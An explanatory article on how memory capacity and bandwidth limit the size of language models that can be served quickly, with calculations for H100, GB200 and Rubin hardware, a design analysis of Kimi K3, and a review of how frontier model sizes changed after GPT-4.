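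Cutting Rubin's bandwidth from the original 1,580 TB per second to the final 1,400 lowers the formula's limit, before rounding, from 98 trillion parameters to 84 trillion. After rounding, both bandwidths give four racks and 83 trillion parameters, but at the final bandwidth, reading memory takes up 37 of the 37.5 milliseconds.

That leaves almost no time for anything else, and the same is true of the GB200 pipeline, where reads take 36 milliseconds. Sending data between chips and racks also takes time, so users would receive fewer than 80 tokens per second. LMSYS measured 60% of the memory limit with long prompts, which would reduce 80 tokens per second to about 50.

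The assumption of three tokens per pass matters even more. DeepSeek-V3 drafts one extra token at a time, and Zhao and colleagues report that this makes generation 1.8 times as fast. At 1.8 tokens per pass, T falls to 22.5 milliseconds, and the limit for GB200 racks falls from 29 to 12 trillion parameters. Storing the weights in eight bits instead of four would halve any of these parameter limits.

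Under Pope's rule, arithmetic separately limits the number of active parameters. A model with 27 trillion total parameters and 8x sparsity would have about 3.4 trillion active ones. In 37.5 milliseconds, a GB200 rack can perform at most 2.7 × 10^16 four-bit operations. Processing three tokens per conversation would use all of them at a batch size of about 1,300 conversations. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters could serve about 120,000 conversations with the same number of operations. The larger model could therefore fit in memory and meet the target speed but cost far more per token.

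### Spreading experts across servers

DeepSeek has served a large model without large domains. In early 2025, it reported generating text with groups of 18 servers, spreading each layer's experts over all 144 GPUs in a group. These were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same memory. Together they read about 480 TB per second, 18 times as much as one server. Spreading the experts in effect increased W, which a pipeline can't do.

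In exchange, all-to-all traffic had to cross the slower network. The 14.8 milliseconds of communication that Zhao and colleagues calculated for such a network would take up about 40% of the 37.5 milliseconds available in each pass. Communication time grows with the number of layers and with the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. If both doubled and each GPU handled the same number of tokens, communication would take about 59 milliseconds, and the model would miss the target even if reading its weights took no time.

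DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network by dividing each layer's experts into eight groups and letting each token use experts from only four of them, which reduced traffic between servers during training. Even so, it reported that users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second on average. DeepSeek's case shows that the domain is not a strict limit, but it is little evidence that much larger models could run quickly this way.

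### Chips with little memory

Groq and Cerebras build chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the processor. SRAM takes up so much space that each chip can hold very little. Hashrate Index lists a Groq 3 chip with about 500 MB of memory and 80 TB per second of bandwidth, so the chip can read all of its memory in about 6 microseconds. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters would fill a thousand of these chips and leave no room for caches.

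If those thousand chips worked strictly one after another, reading all the weights would take about 6 milliseconds, well within the 37.5 allowed. T × W for a single Groq chip is 3 TB, three times the figure for an H100 server, which has more than a thousand times the memory. A long chain of small memories can serve a large model quickly, provided that the chips pass data along with very little delay. The formula predicts this result, which would make no sense if capacity set the limit.

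Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. The company says each one has 44 GB of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 TB per second. A trillion four-bit parameters would fill 12 wafers, not counting any caches. The main obstacle with these designs is how much hardware a company must buy to hold the model. NVIDIA sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside its Rubin racks, which have the HBM that the Groq chips lack. It markets the combination for trillion-parameter models with million-token contexts.

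### Users who can wait

The target of 80 tokens per second is also a choice. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may be content with 20, and a company that processes documents overnight may accept less. With the other assumptions unchanged, and without rounding to whole domains, the limit in trillions of parameters is:

| Tokens per second per user | H100 servers | GB200 racks | Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
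| 160 | 0.4 | 8 | 32 |
| 80 | 1.4 | 29 | 84 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 73 | 189 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 159 | 399 |

At a quarter of the speed, H100 servers and GB200 racks can serve models more than five times as large. But serving those models is expensive, because each token uses four times as much chip time. Each pass takes four times as long, while the batch stays the same size because each domain still has room for only one batch's worth of caches. The models also need long pipelines. The largest one in the GB200 column would need about 12 racks, and delays between racks would reduce the speed further.

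The limit is thus economic rather than physical. A company can exceed it by accepting slower answers, spreading experts over a slower network, buying a great many chips with fast memory, or keeping fewer or shorter conversations in each batch. Below the limit, extra total parameters can add little to the cost of serving. If the chips spend longer on arithmetic than on reading memory, they can read more weights without lengthening the pass, so an operator has little reason to stay far below the limit.

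Far above the limit, though, serving a model on H100 servers becomes impractical. The model with 27 trillion parameters that two GB200 racks could serve at 80 tokens per second would need 43 H100 servers in a pipeline, and each user would receive fewer than 6 tokens per second. A server also has room for only about a twentieth as much cache as a rack. With conversations of the same length, each batch would be about a twentieth the size, and the chips would have to read about 15 times as many bytes per token.

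## How do designers fit more model into the same memory?

Developers who can't get larger scale-up domains can redesign the model instead. They can save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits or making the caches smaller. They can also make the model sparser, which mostly uses extra memory to save arithmetic. Any of these changes can affect quality, which researchers usually measure by a model's loss. The better a model predicts text it hasn't seen, the lower its loss.

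### What extra total parameters buy

Early mixture-of-experts models needed a lot of memory for a modest gain. In the lecture for Patel's podcast, Pope reads an example off a chart in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Clark and colleagues. A model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. That is 64 times as many experts for roughly a fourfold saving in active parameters. Pope still considers this worthwhile for a service with many users, because each read of the extra weights serves more requests when the batch is larger. But a larger batch doesn't reduce the memory capacity that the extra weights take up.

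Newer designs use more and smaller experts, and recent studies find that quality keeps improving at much higher sparsity. Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026) trained models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters and fitted a formula to their losses. For a fixed amount of training arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose to about 67x, the highest level the formula covers, so within that range arithmetic alone gives a developer no reason to stop adding experts.

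Training hardware can be a reason to choose a less sparse model. Sarkar and colleagues also worked out what a developer could train in five days on four servers of NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Chips spend less of their time on useful arithmetic when a model is very sparse, partly because they have to send tokens to and from so many experts. Above a sparsity of about 25x, the cluster could no longer finish the amount of training the formula required. When the researchers accounted for this, the best sparsity was below the maximum, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than at 67x. This limit comes from training on a small cluster, so it is weak evidence about how sparse a model a company can serve.

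*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau, reports 446 experiments suggesting that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total grows, so frontier models should be sparser than small ones. Moonshot's models don't follow this pattern. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion total parameters, more than two and a half times as many as Kimi K2, but is slightly less sparse, according to a summary of its technical report.

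Moonshot nevertheless describes K3 as the sparser design, because its router picks 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56, while K2's picks one in 48. That ratio leaves out the shared parts, which hold more than half of K3's active parameters. Moonshot also says K3 turns training compute into quality about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but it credits the new attention design, better training data and other changes as well as the experts, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of sparsity alone.

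### Choosing active parameters when memory is fixed

Most of these results show what happens when a developer adds total parameters without adding active ones. But when a model has to fit into a particular server, the total is fixed and the developer can vary only the active parameters. In that case, lower sparsity gives better quality. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) recommends filling the memory with as many total parameters as possible, then using more experts per token until inference becomes too expensive. It also finds that dividing the same total among more experts has a drawback, because the model must then have fewer or narrower layers.

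Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that mixture-of-experts models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones, so a dense model isn't always best when memory is short. They ran more than 280 experiments with models of up to 5 billion total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size, so the same training budget covers more text.

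The table below compares two hypothetical models that take up the same memory. The last row gives the batch size under Pope's rule from earlier, which is 300 times the sparsity.

| | 32 billion active | 125 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Sparsity | 31 | 8 |
| Operations per token | 64 billion | 250 billion |
| Batch at which arithmetic takes as long as reading weights | 9,400 | 2,400 |

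The denser model should be better, but it takes four times as much arithmetic to train on the same text and to process each prompt. A developer with plenty of memory but little computing power would choose the sparser model, which also needs four times as many simultaneous conversations to keep the chips busy.

Long conversations weaken the case for very few active parameters. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1 with 8,000-token conversations, arithmetic took less than a fifth as long as reading memory. By that calculation, the model could have had more than five times as many active parameters without generating text more slowly, if its cache and total parameters stayed the same. Prefill would still have required more computation.

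Leading American developers may have made different choices. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a June 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital (*Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*) that OpenAI's models are "much more sparse" than Anthropic's, which are still sparse but generally denser. He also said that OpenAI's designs suit NVIDIA's GPUs, while Anthropic's and Google's may be better suited to training on TPUs. His claims are informed, but he gave no parameter counts and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes them, so the comparison of sparsity can't be checked against official figures.

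### Fewer bits per weight

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, and a 4-bit number at most 16. Sixteen values are too few to cover the range of a model's weights, so 4-bit formats divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scaling factor. In MXFP4, the format Moonshot uses for K3, 32 weights share one 8-bit factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The factor is a power of two, and each 4-bit number stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

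Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.045 and the factor is 1/128. That weight becomes 6/128, or about 0.047. A weight of 0.013 becomes 1.5/128, or about 0.012, and a weight of 0.001 becomes zero. An unusually large weight requires a larger factor for its whole group, which rounds more of the other weights to zero, so designers keep the groups small.

A developer can round a model's weights after training. This takes little compute, but the model wasn't trained with rounded weights, so rounding can make it less accurate. The loss tends to be greater in models trained on a lot of text for their size. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights at every training step before using them, and applies the corrections to a more precise copy. The model thus learns weights that still work after rounding.

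According to its model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained K3 this way from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from examples of good answers. K3 also uses 8-bit numbers for the intermediate values that go into its experts.

The scores in K3's model card show that a model with 4-bit weights can perform close to the best. K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But without tools, it scored only 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, against 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Rounding might account for some of that gap, but so might differences in size, data or training. The model card doesn't compare K3 with a 16-bit version of itself, so the scores don't isolate the effect of rounding.

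### Smaller caches

In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. In many later models, several heads share them. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so 16 heads share each set and the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would otherwise be. Each head still has its own query, the list of numbers that the model compares with the keys, but sharing keys and values leaves the heads less room to specialise.

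DeepSeek's latent attention, which the Kimi K2 models also use, instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers. K3's list has 576 numbers for each token and layer. Its 96 heads would otherwise need 24,576, nearly 43 times as many. The heads can differ more than heads that share keys, but everything they retrieve has to fit into the short list.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the chips read. The model keeps entries for the whole conversation but selects only some of them at each step. Pope says that in DeepSeek's published versions, the amount read grows roughly with the square root of the conversation's length, so a conversation four times as long would need only twice as much reading. If the selection misses a relevant passage, the model can't use it at that step. The method also saves little memory, since the model may need the unselected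 entries later.

Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of fixed size. In K3, each head's table S has 128 rows and 128 columns. In the simplest version, the model adds the product of each new token's key k and value v to the table, and later retrieves information by multiplying the table by a query q:

S ← S + k vᵀ

output = Sᵀ q

Simple addition never removes anything. SGLang, an open-source serving program, gives an example in its guide to *Kimi K3*. A text first puts a man called Zhang San in Beijing and later says that he has moved to Shanghai. Asked where he lives, a model that only adds would probably retrieve a blend of the two cities. The delta rule solves this by looking up what the table already holds for the key and writing only the difference:

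S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The model computes a β between 0 and 1 for each token. When β is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also shrinks old entries before each update, at a rate the model computes separately for each row. This makes room for new information and helps the model distinguish recent tokens from distant ones.

Even with these corrections, a table of fixed size can hold only a limited amount. Two entries stay separate only if their keys are at right angles, and a table with 128 rows has room for at most 128 such keys. With more entries than that, some interfere with each other. K3 therefore uses latent attention, which keeps a separate record of every token, in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69.

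On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long inputs, K3 scored 74.7%, higher than any of the five models in Moonshot's comparison. That makes a large loss of long-context ability unlikely, though it doesn't show how K3 would have done with latent attention throughout.

### Kimi K3's memory, calculated from its design

SemiAnalysis's page on *Kimi K3* lists the model's dimensions. Its 2.78 trillion parameters take up memory as follows, counting three matrices in each expert:

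- Experts chosen by the router: 92 layers × 896 experts × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 2.723 trillion parameters
- All other parts: 2.78 − 2.723 = 0.057 trillion parameters
- Experts at 4.25 bits: 1,446 GB
- Other parts at 16 bits: 115 GB
- Total: 1,561 GB

The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded files at 1,560.94 GB. The calculated size is closer to this than the method can guarantee, because the total parameter count is rounded and could shift the result by about 10 GB either way. If every weight were stored at 16 bits, the weights would take up 5.6 TB.

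The calculation also shows why Moonshot left attention and the shared parts at higher precision. They make up only 2% of the parameters, so storing them in 4-bit format too would save just 84 GB. Errors in them would also affect every token, whereas an error in one expert affects only the tokens routed to it.

K3 also saves memory by using narrower experts. It represents each token by 7,168 numbers, but compresses them to 3,584 before sending the token to the chosen experts. This halves the size of each expert and the traffic between GPUs. With full-width experts, the 1,446 GB would have been about 2,900 GB.

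At two bytes per number, each latent-attention layer caches 1,152 bytes per token. Each linear-attention layer stores 96 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, regardless of the conversation's length. At four bytes per number, the tables in all 69 linear-attention layers take up 434 MB, or 54 MB on each of eight GPUs, which matches the figure in SGLang's guide.

| Attention in K3's 93 layers | Bytes per added token | Conversation of 1,048,576 tokens |
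|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 4,571,136 | 4,793 GB |
| Latent attention in every layer | 107,136 | 112 GB |
| Latent in 24 layers, linear in 69 (actual design) | 27,648 | 29 GB |

Linear attention saves memory only in long conversations. Below about 5,500 tokens, its fixed tables take up more memory than latent attention would in the same layers. K3 needs more memory than Kimi K2, which stores 70,272 bytes per token, for any conversation shorter than about 10,000 tokens.

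The tables also make it harder to reuse earlier work. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, and a service can normally reuse the cache for that text. A list of keys and values can be cut off at any token, but a linear-attention table changes with every token, so the service has to save copies at chosen points. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes saving one at the end of each prompt and, for example, every 32,000 tokens in between. If a new request diverges from the old text between two copies, the chips must recompute the shared text after the earlier copy.

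Dividing the memory left after loading the weights by 29.4 GB, the full cost of a conversation of maximum length, gives:

| Hardware | HBM | Left after weights | Full-length conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 GPUs | 1,128 GB | does not fit | 0 |
| 8 B200 GPUs | 1,536 GB | does not fit | 0 |
| 8 B300 GPUs | 2,224 GB | 663 GB | 22 |
| 16 H200 GPUs | 2,256 GB | 695 GB | 23 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | 13,824 GB | 12,263 GB | 417 |

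These are upper limits, since the chips also need working memory. vLLM lists eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest way to run K3, which it says "can barely fit" in an eight-B300 server. With B200-generation GPUs, it lists a minimum of 16. The table's figure of 22 conversations applies only if the server stores each cache once. If every GPU keeps a copy of the latent-attention cache, only two conversations fit.

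Older chips can also run K3. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with eight H200s each. The weights took up 102.75 GB on each GPU, or 1,644 GB in total. That is 83 GB more than the model files, probably because each GPU needs its own copy of some parts of the model.

A system that can hold a model may still be too small to serve it cheaply. By Pope's rule, a model with K3's sparsity needs a batch of about 8,000 conversations before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. A 10,000-token conversation takes up 0.71 GB, so eight B300s have room for about 930 of them and a GB200 rack for about 17,000. This may be why Moonshot recommends systems with 64 or more chips, even though eight can hold the model.

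### Does compression change how a model behaves?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and treat groups of people fairly. Rounding the weights afterwards changes nearly all of them slightly, and an unchanged score on a general benchmark doesn't show that the model still behaves this way. Even an unchanged refusal rate doesn't show it, because the rate stays the same if the model stops refusing 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests and starts refusing 20 others.

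A fair test would therefore run the same prompts through the model before and after compression, with the same instructions, software and sampling settings. It would compare the answers one by one and repeat each prompt several times. Most services choose tokens partly at random, so without repeats a researcher could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of rounding.

K3's published scores can't settle the question, because the model card covers reasoning, coding, tool use and vision but has no results for refusals, honesty or bias. K3 does avoid one risk, which is that compressing a model after safety training could weaken the effects of that training. Moonshot introduced rounding at the start of fine-tuning, so any safety training at that stage or later already used rounded weights, and a provider that runs the released files unchanged doesn't compress them further. When someone compresses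 a model after all its training is complete, the developer may have run its safety tests on a version that few people use.

But not everyone runs K3 in the form Moonshot released. NVIDIA distributes its own version in another 4-bit format, NVFP4. Even the original files can give slightly different results on different hardware. Moonshot trained the model with 8-bit intermediate values in its experts. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the software in the user's report normally multiplies the 4-bit weights by 16-bit values. This differs from the calculation used in training, though the higher precision is unlikely to do much harm.

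Customers usually can't see which version of a model a provider is running. Moonshot's Kimi website lists a tool to address this, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Such a check can catch a provider whose version performs worse than the developer's. It can reveal a change in safety behaviour only if its prompts include requests that the original model refuses, or questions likely to draw a confident but unfounded answer.

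## Did memory limits shrink frontier models after GPT-4, and did larger racks let them grow?

OpenAI's largest model grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020 and, according to rumour, 1.8 trillion in 2023. After that, the leading models apparently became smaller for a year or two, while most companies were serving them from 8-GPU servers, then grew again as larger scale-up domains became common. The timing suggests that memory was the reason, but much else changed in those years.

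### The record of model sizes

Most figures for closed models are estimates. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred sizes from speed and price. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead measured how many facts a model knows. A model can't work out the year in which a minor museum opened, so it has to store it, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li put about 1,300 questions, from easy to very obscure, to 93 open models of known size and fitted a line to the results:

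accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.242

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. The ranges in brackets below are Li's 90% intervals.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | rumoured |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | estimated by Erdil |
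| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | estimated by Erdil |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | disclosed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | stated by Elon Musk |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 3.0 trillion (0.9–9.6) | estimated by Li |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | disclosed |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) | estimated by Li |
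| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | estimated by Li |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | estimated by Li |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | stated by Elon Musk |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | disclosed |

Li's method can be badly wrong for a single model. It estimates DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 2.2 trillion parameters when the model reasons before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't. It also counts refusals as wrong answers, which makes cautious models look small, and it puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. The fit included only two model sizes above a trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that an earlier version of the study described one scoring rule but applied another. Under that version's penalty for wrong answers, the choice of rule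 moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 1.5 to 4.9 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty.

Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, gives their sizes in public remarks rather than technical documents. His figures agree fairly well with Li's estimates, which are about 2 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4. For Grok 4.2, MindStudio, a software company, quotes Musk as saying "just 0.5t", and Li estimates 0.7 trillion.

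Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Growth of 5% a year adds up to 28% over five years, so Omdia's 2021 baseline must be much larger than GPT-3, probably one of that year's experimental trillion-parameter models. Kimi K3, which came three years after GPT-4, is a little over 50% larger than GPT-4's rumoured size.

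### How Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o

In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of inference costs developed at the research group Epoch AI to calculate how fast and how cheaply H200s, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He found that comfortably exceeding 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price, with some profit, required a version with about an eighth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, or around 200 billion. He warns that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

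Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very well optimised system might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a substantial profit, so he concluded that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. He also noticed that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context, and settled on 400 billion parameters as a reasonable guess.

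Both estimates depend on the rumour about GPT-4. If GPT-4 had half as many parameters as rumoured, the estimate for GPT-4o would halve too. Speculative decoding can double a model's speed, so it could also have made a larger model look small. The calculation assumes eight-GPU servers, so it isn't independent evidence that those servers forced OpenAI to shrink its models. A larger model could have had the same speed and price on larger domains.

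Li's formula offers a partial check. GPT-4o answered 65.4% of the questions, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, just within Erdil's margin. But the original GPT-4 answered only 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion. By this measure, GPT-4 was 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, rather than 8 times.

Open models make it more plausible that OpenAI's models shrank, because they show that a company could match GPT-4 with far fewer parameters. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored better than the original GPT-4 on the benchmark index that Erdil consulted.

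### The case for memory

For a given amount of training arithmetic, one combination of model size and training text gives the lowest loss. Researchers call it compute-optimal. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 put it at about 40 tokens of text per parameter for a dense model. One calculation used in forecasts assumes three times as many, or 120 tokens per active parameter, for a model with 8x sparsity. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so:

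training operations = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 720 × (active parameters)²

In early 2024, a leading company could have trained a model on 32,000 H100s for three months. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, the GPUs would have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute-optimal model for that budget would have had 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion total parameters. The table compares such models with the limits derived earlier for a service that generates 80 tokens per second with 4-bit weights.

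| Year | Training operations within a leading company's reach | Compute-optimal total parameters | Serving limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion (H100 servers) |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion (H100 servers) |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion (H100 servers) or 27 trillion (GB200 racks) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10.7 trillion | 27 trillion (GB200 racks) |

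On these assumptions, a GPT-4-sized model was near the limit in 2023, and a year later the best model a company could train was three times too large to serve at that speed. The larger racks raised the limit about twentyfold. NVIDIA announced them in 2024, but they reached data centres in quantity only during 2025 and 2026.

In a lecture on his podcast, Patel put a version of this explanation to Pope, asking whether companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory to hold a five-trillion-parameter model and its caches. Pope first called larger domains "a huge unlock". He later attributed the benefit to bandwidth rather than capacity, since a pipeline can provide capacity. He said each GPU's bandwidth rises by perhaps 1.5 to 2 times per generation, whereas the number of GPUs that can read in parallel rose about eightfold in one step.

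The weights of the 4.2-trillion-parameter model take up 2.1 TB at four bits. H100 servers in a pipeline would need about 78 milliseconds to read them, so each user would receive at most 13 tokens per second, or 38 if the model produced three tokens per pass. A GB200 rack could read them in less than 4 milliseconds. Companies could have served larger models in 2024, but only slowly and at a high price. Erdil calculated that the hardware of the time could run a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens.

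### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried offering a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, before it had many of the new racks. It did not publish the model's size. If GPT-4.5 had 7.3 trillion parameters, which would have been compute-optimal that year, reading its weights would limit each user to about 7 tokens per second on H100 servers, 17 on B200 servers and 158 on a GB200 rack. These figures assume four-bit weights and one token per pass, and ignore caches. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, and announced less than two months later that it would withdraw the model from its API. The high price and early withdrawal are what one would expect if the memory explanation is right.

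But GPT-4.5 also disappointed people who could afford it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". Slow generation may have contributed, because reinforcement learning, which has done much to improve coding, consists largely of generating text and would have been slow and expensive on the same servers. Yet OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 under that name, even after it had more racks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If a lack of racks had been the only obstacle, OpenAI would probably have returned to its largest model.

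### Other reasons to build smaller models

Erdil's own explanation starts with demand. After ChatGPT, companies had far more users than expected, and answering them became a large part of a model's lifetime cost, so it made sense to train smaller models on more text than was compute-optimal. Llama 3 70B, for example, is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took much more compute to train. Companies also used distillation, in which a large model helps train a smaller one, and Erdil thinks they probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

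Demand and memory are hard to separate as explanations, because the number of users determines how much money a company loses by serving a model inefficiently. But they would affect sparsity differently. The arithmetic needed per token depends on active parameters, so a company that wanted only to save arithmetic could have kept GPT-4's total parameters and used fewer of them per token. A fall in total parameters would point more specifically to memory. Erdil's method can't show which happened because it scales total and active parameters down together. The knowledge test is more relevant, since Li found that total parameters predict a model's factual knowledge better than active parameters do, but its errors are too large to settle the question.

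Researchers had also changed their minds about the compute-optimal size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended making a model about five times larger for every tenfold increase in training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that threefold was better and that models needed much more text, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. This explains why models would grow more slowly, but not why they would shrink while training compute was rising. The calculation above already accounts for this change.

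Reasoning models gave companies another reason to prefer fast, cheap tokens. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, the user waits much longer for an answer, so generating text at human reading speed is no longer enough. This makes the bandwidth of small domains a more serious obstacle, so the rise of reasoning models adds to the memory explanation as much as it competes with it. Synthetic data is a separate factor, because a company can spend compute on generating better training text instead of on training a larger model.

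Training chips were scarce as well. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. You told Transformer that tying up that many for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning offered similar gains for a fraction of the cost. You expected no run of that size before 2027, but the table above assumes one was affordable for a 2026 model. If You is right, training compute may have limited model size even after the racks removed the limit on serving.

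Planned training compute mainly determined the size of at least one large model of 2024. Meta's scaling experiments showed that 402 billion parameters would be optimal for the compute it planned to use, and it built Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Memory affected how Meta served the model, and the company released an 8-bit version so that the weights would fit in a single eight-GPU server.

### Did companies with larger domains ship larger models sooner?

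If memory was the main constraint, Google should have been first to offer larger models, then Anthropic once it had Amazon's 64-chip domains, then companies that relied on NVIDIA.

Google had large domains years before the others. Patel suggested that this explained why Gemini had seemed to be ahead. Pope, who wasn't at Google at the time, said he couldn't tell how much of this apparent lead came from larger domains and sparser models and how much from better architecture and data. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimate of any 2025 model in Li's main list, at 3.0 trillion parameters compared with about 2.0 trillion for GPT-5. This fits Patel's suggestion, but the gap is much smaller than the margin of error. The sizes of Google's 2024 models would be a better test, because its rivals were most constrained then, but Google hasn't published them.

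Anthropic's prices fit the explanation too. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and $25 for Opus 4.5 later that year. The post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* proposes that Anthropic designed Opus 4 for Amazon's Trainium2 racks, which were still being built, and that the model was slow and expensive until they were ready. If every Opus 4 model shared one pretrained base, better hardware would naturally explain the price cut.

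Li's data are some evidence against a shared base. Two models with the same weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, and unrelated models almost never do. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of the nine questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so on only about 9% of 33 questions, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on none of 15. Li treats samples this small as only suggestive, and extensive further training could change a model's mistakes even if its base stayed the same. Still, the price may have fallen partly because Anthropic was selling a different model.

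OpenAI depended heavily on NVIDIA, and the estimated sizes of its models follow the arrival of the racks fairly well. Li's estimates for the standard versions of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 range from about 0.6 to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, jumps to 4.7 trillion. Li interprets this jump as a real increase in size. GPT-5 fits the pattern less well because its estimate, 2.0 trillion, is higher than those for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

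The Grok models contradict the simple account in which memory limits shrank models and larger racks let them grow. By Musk's figures, xAI was offering Grok 3, with 3 trillion parameters, in February 2025, when 72-GPU racks were still scarce, and then cut the size to 0.5 trillion for Grok 4.2. tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* reports his figures for the models that followed, 1.5 and 2.1 trillion, both still smaller than Grok 3. xAI may have been able to start so large because a company with fewer users can more easily afford to serve a large model inefficiently. Larger racks can't explain the later reduction. xAI
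still reached the frontier with a smaller model. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of benchmarks.

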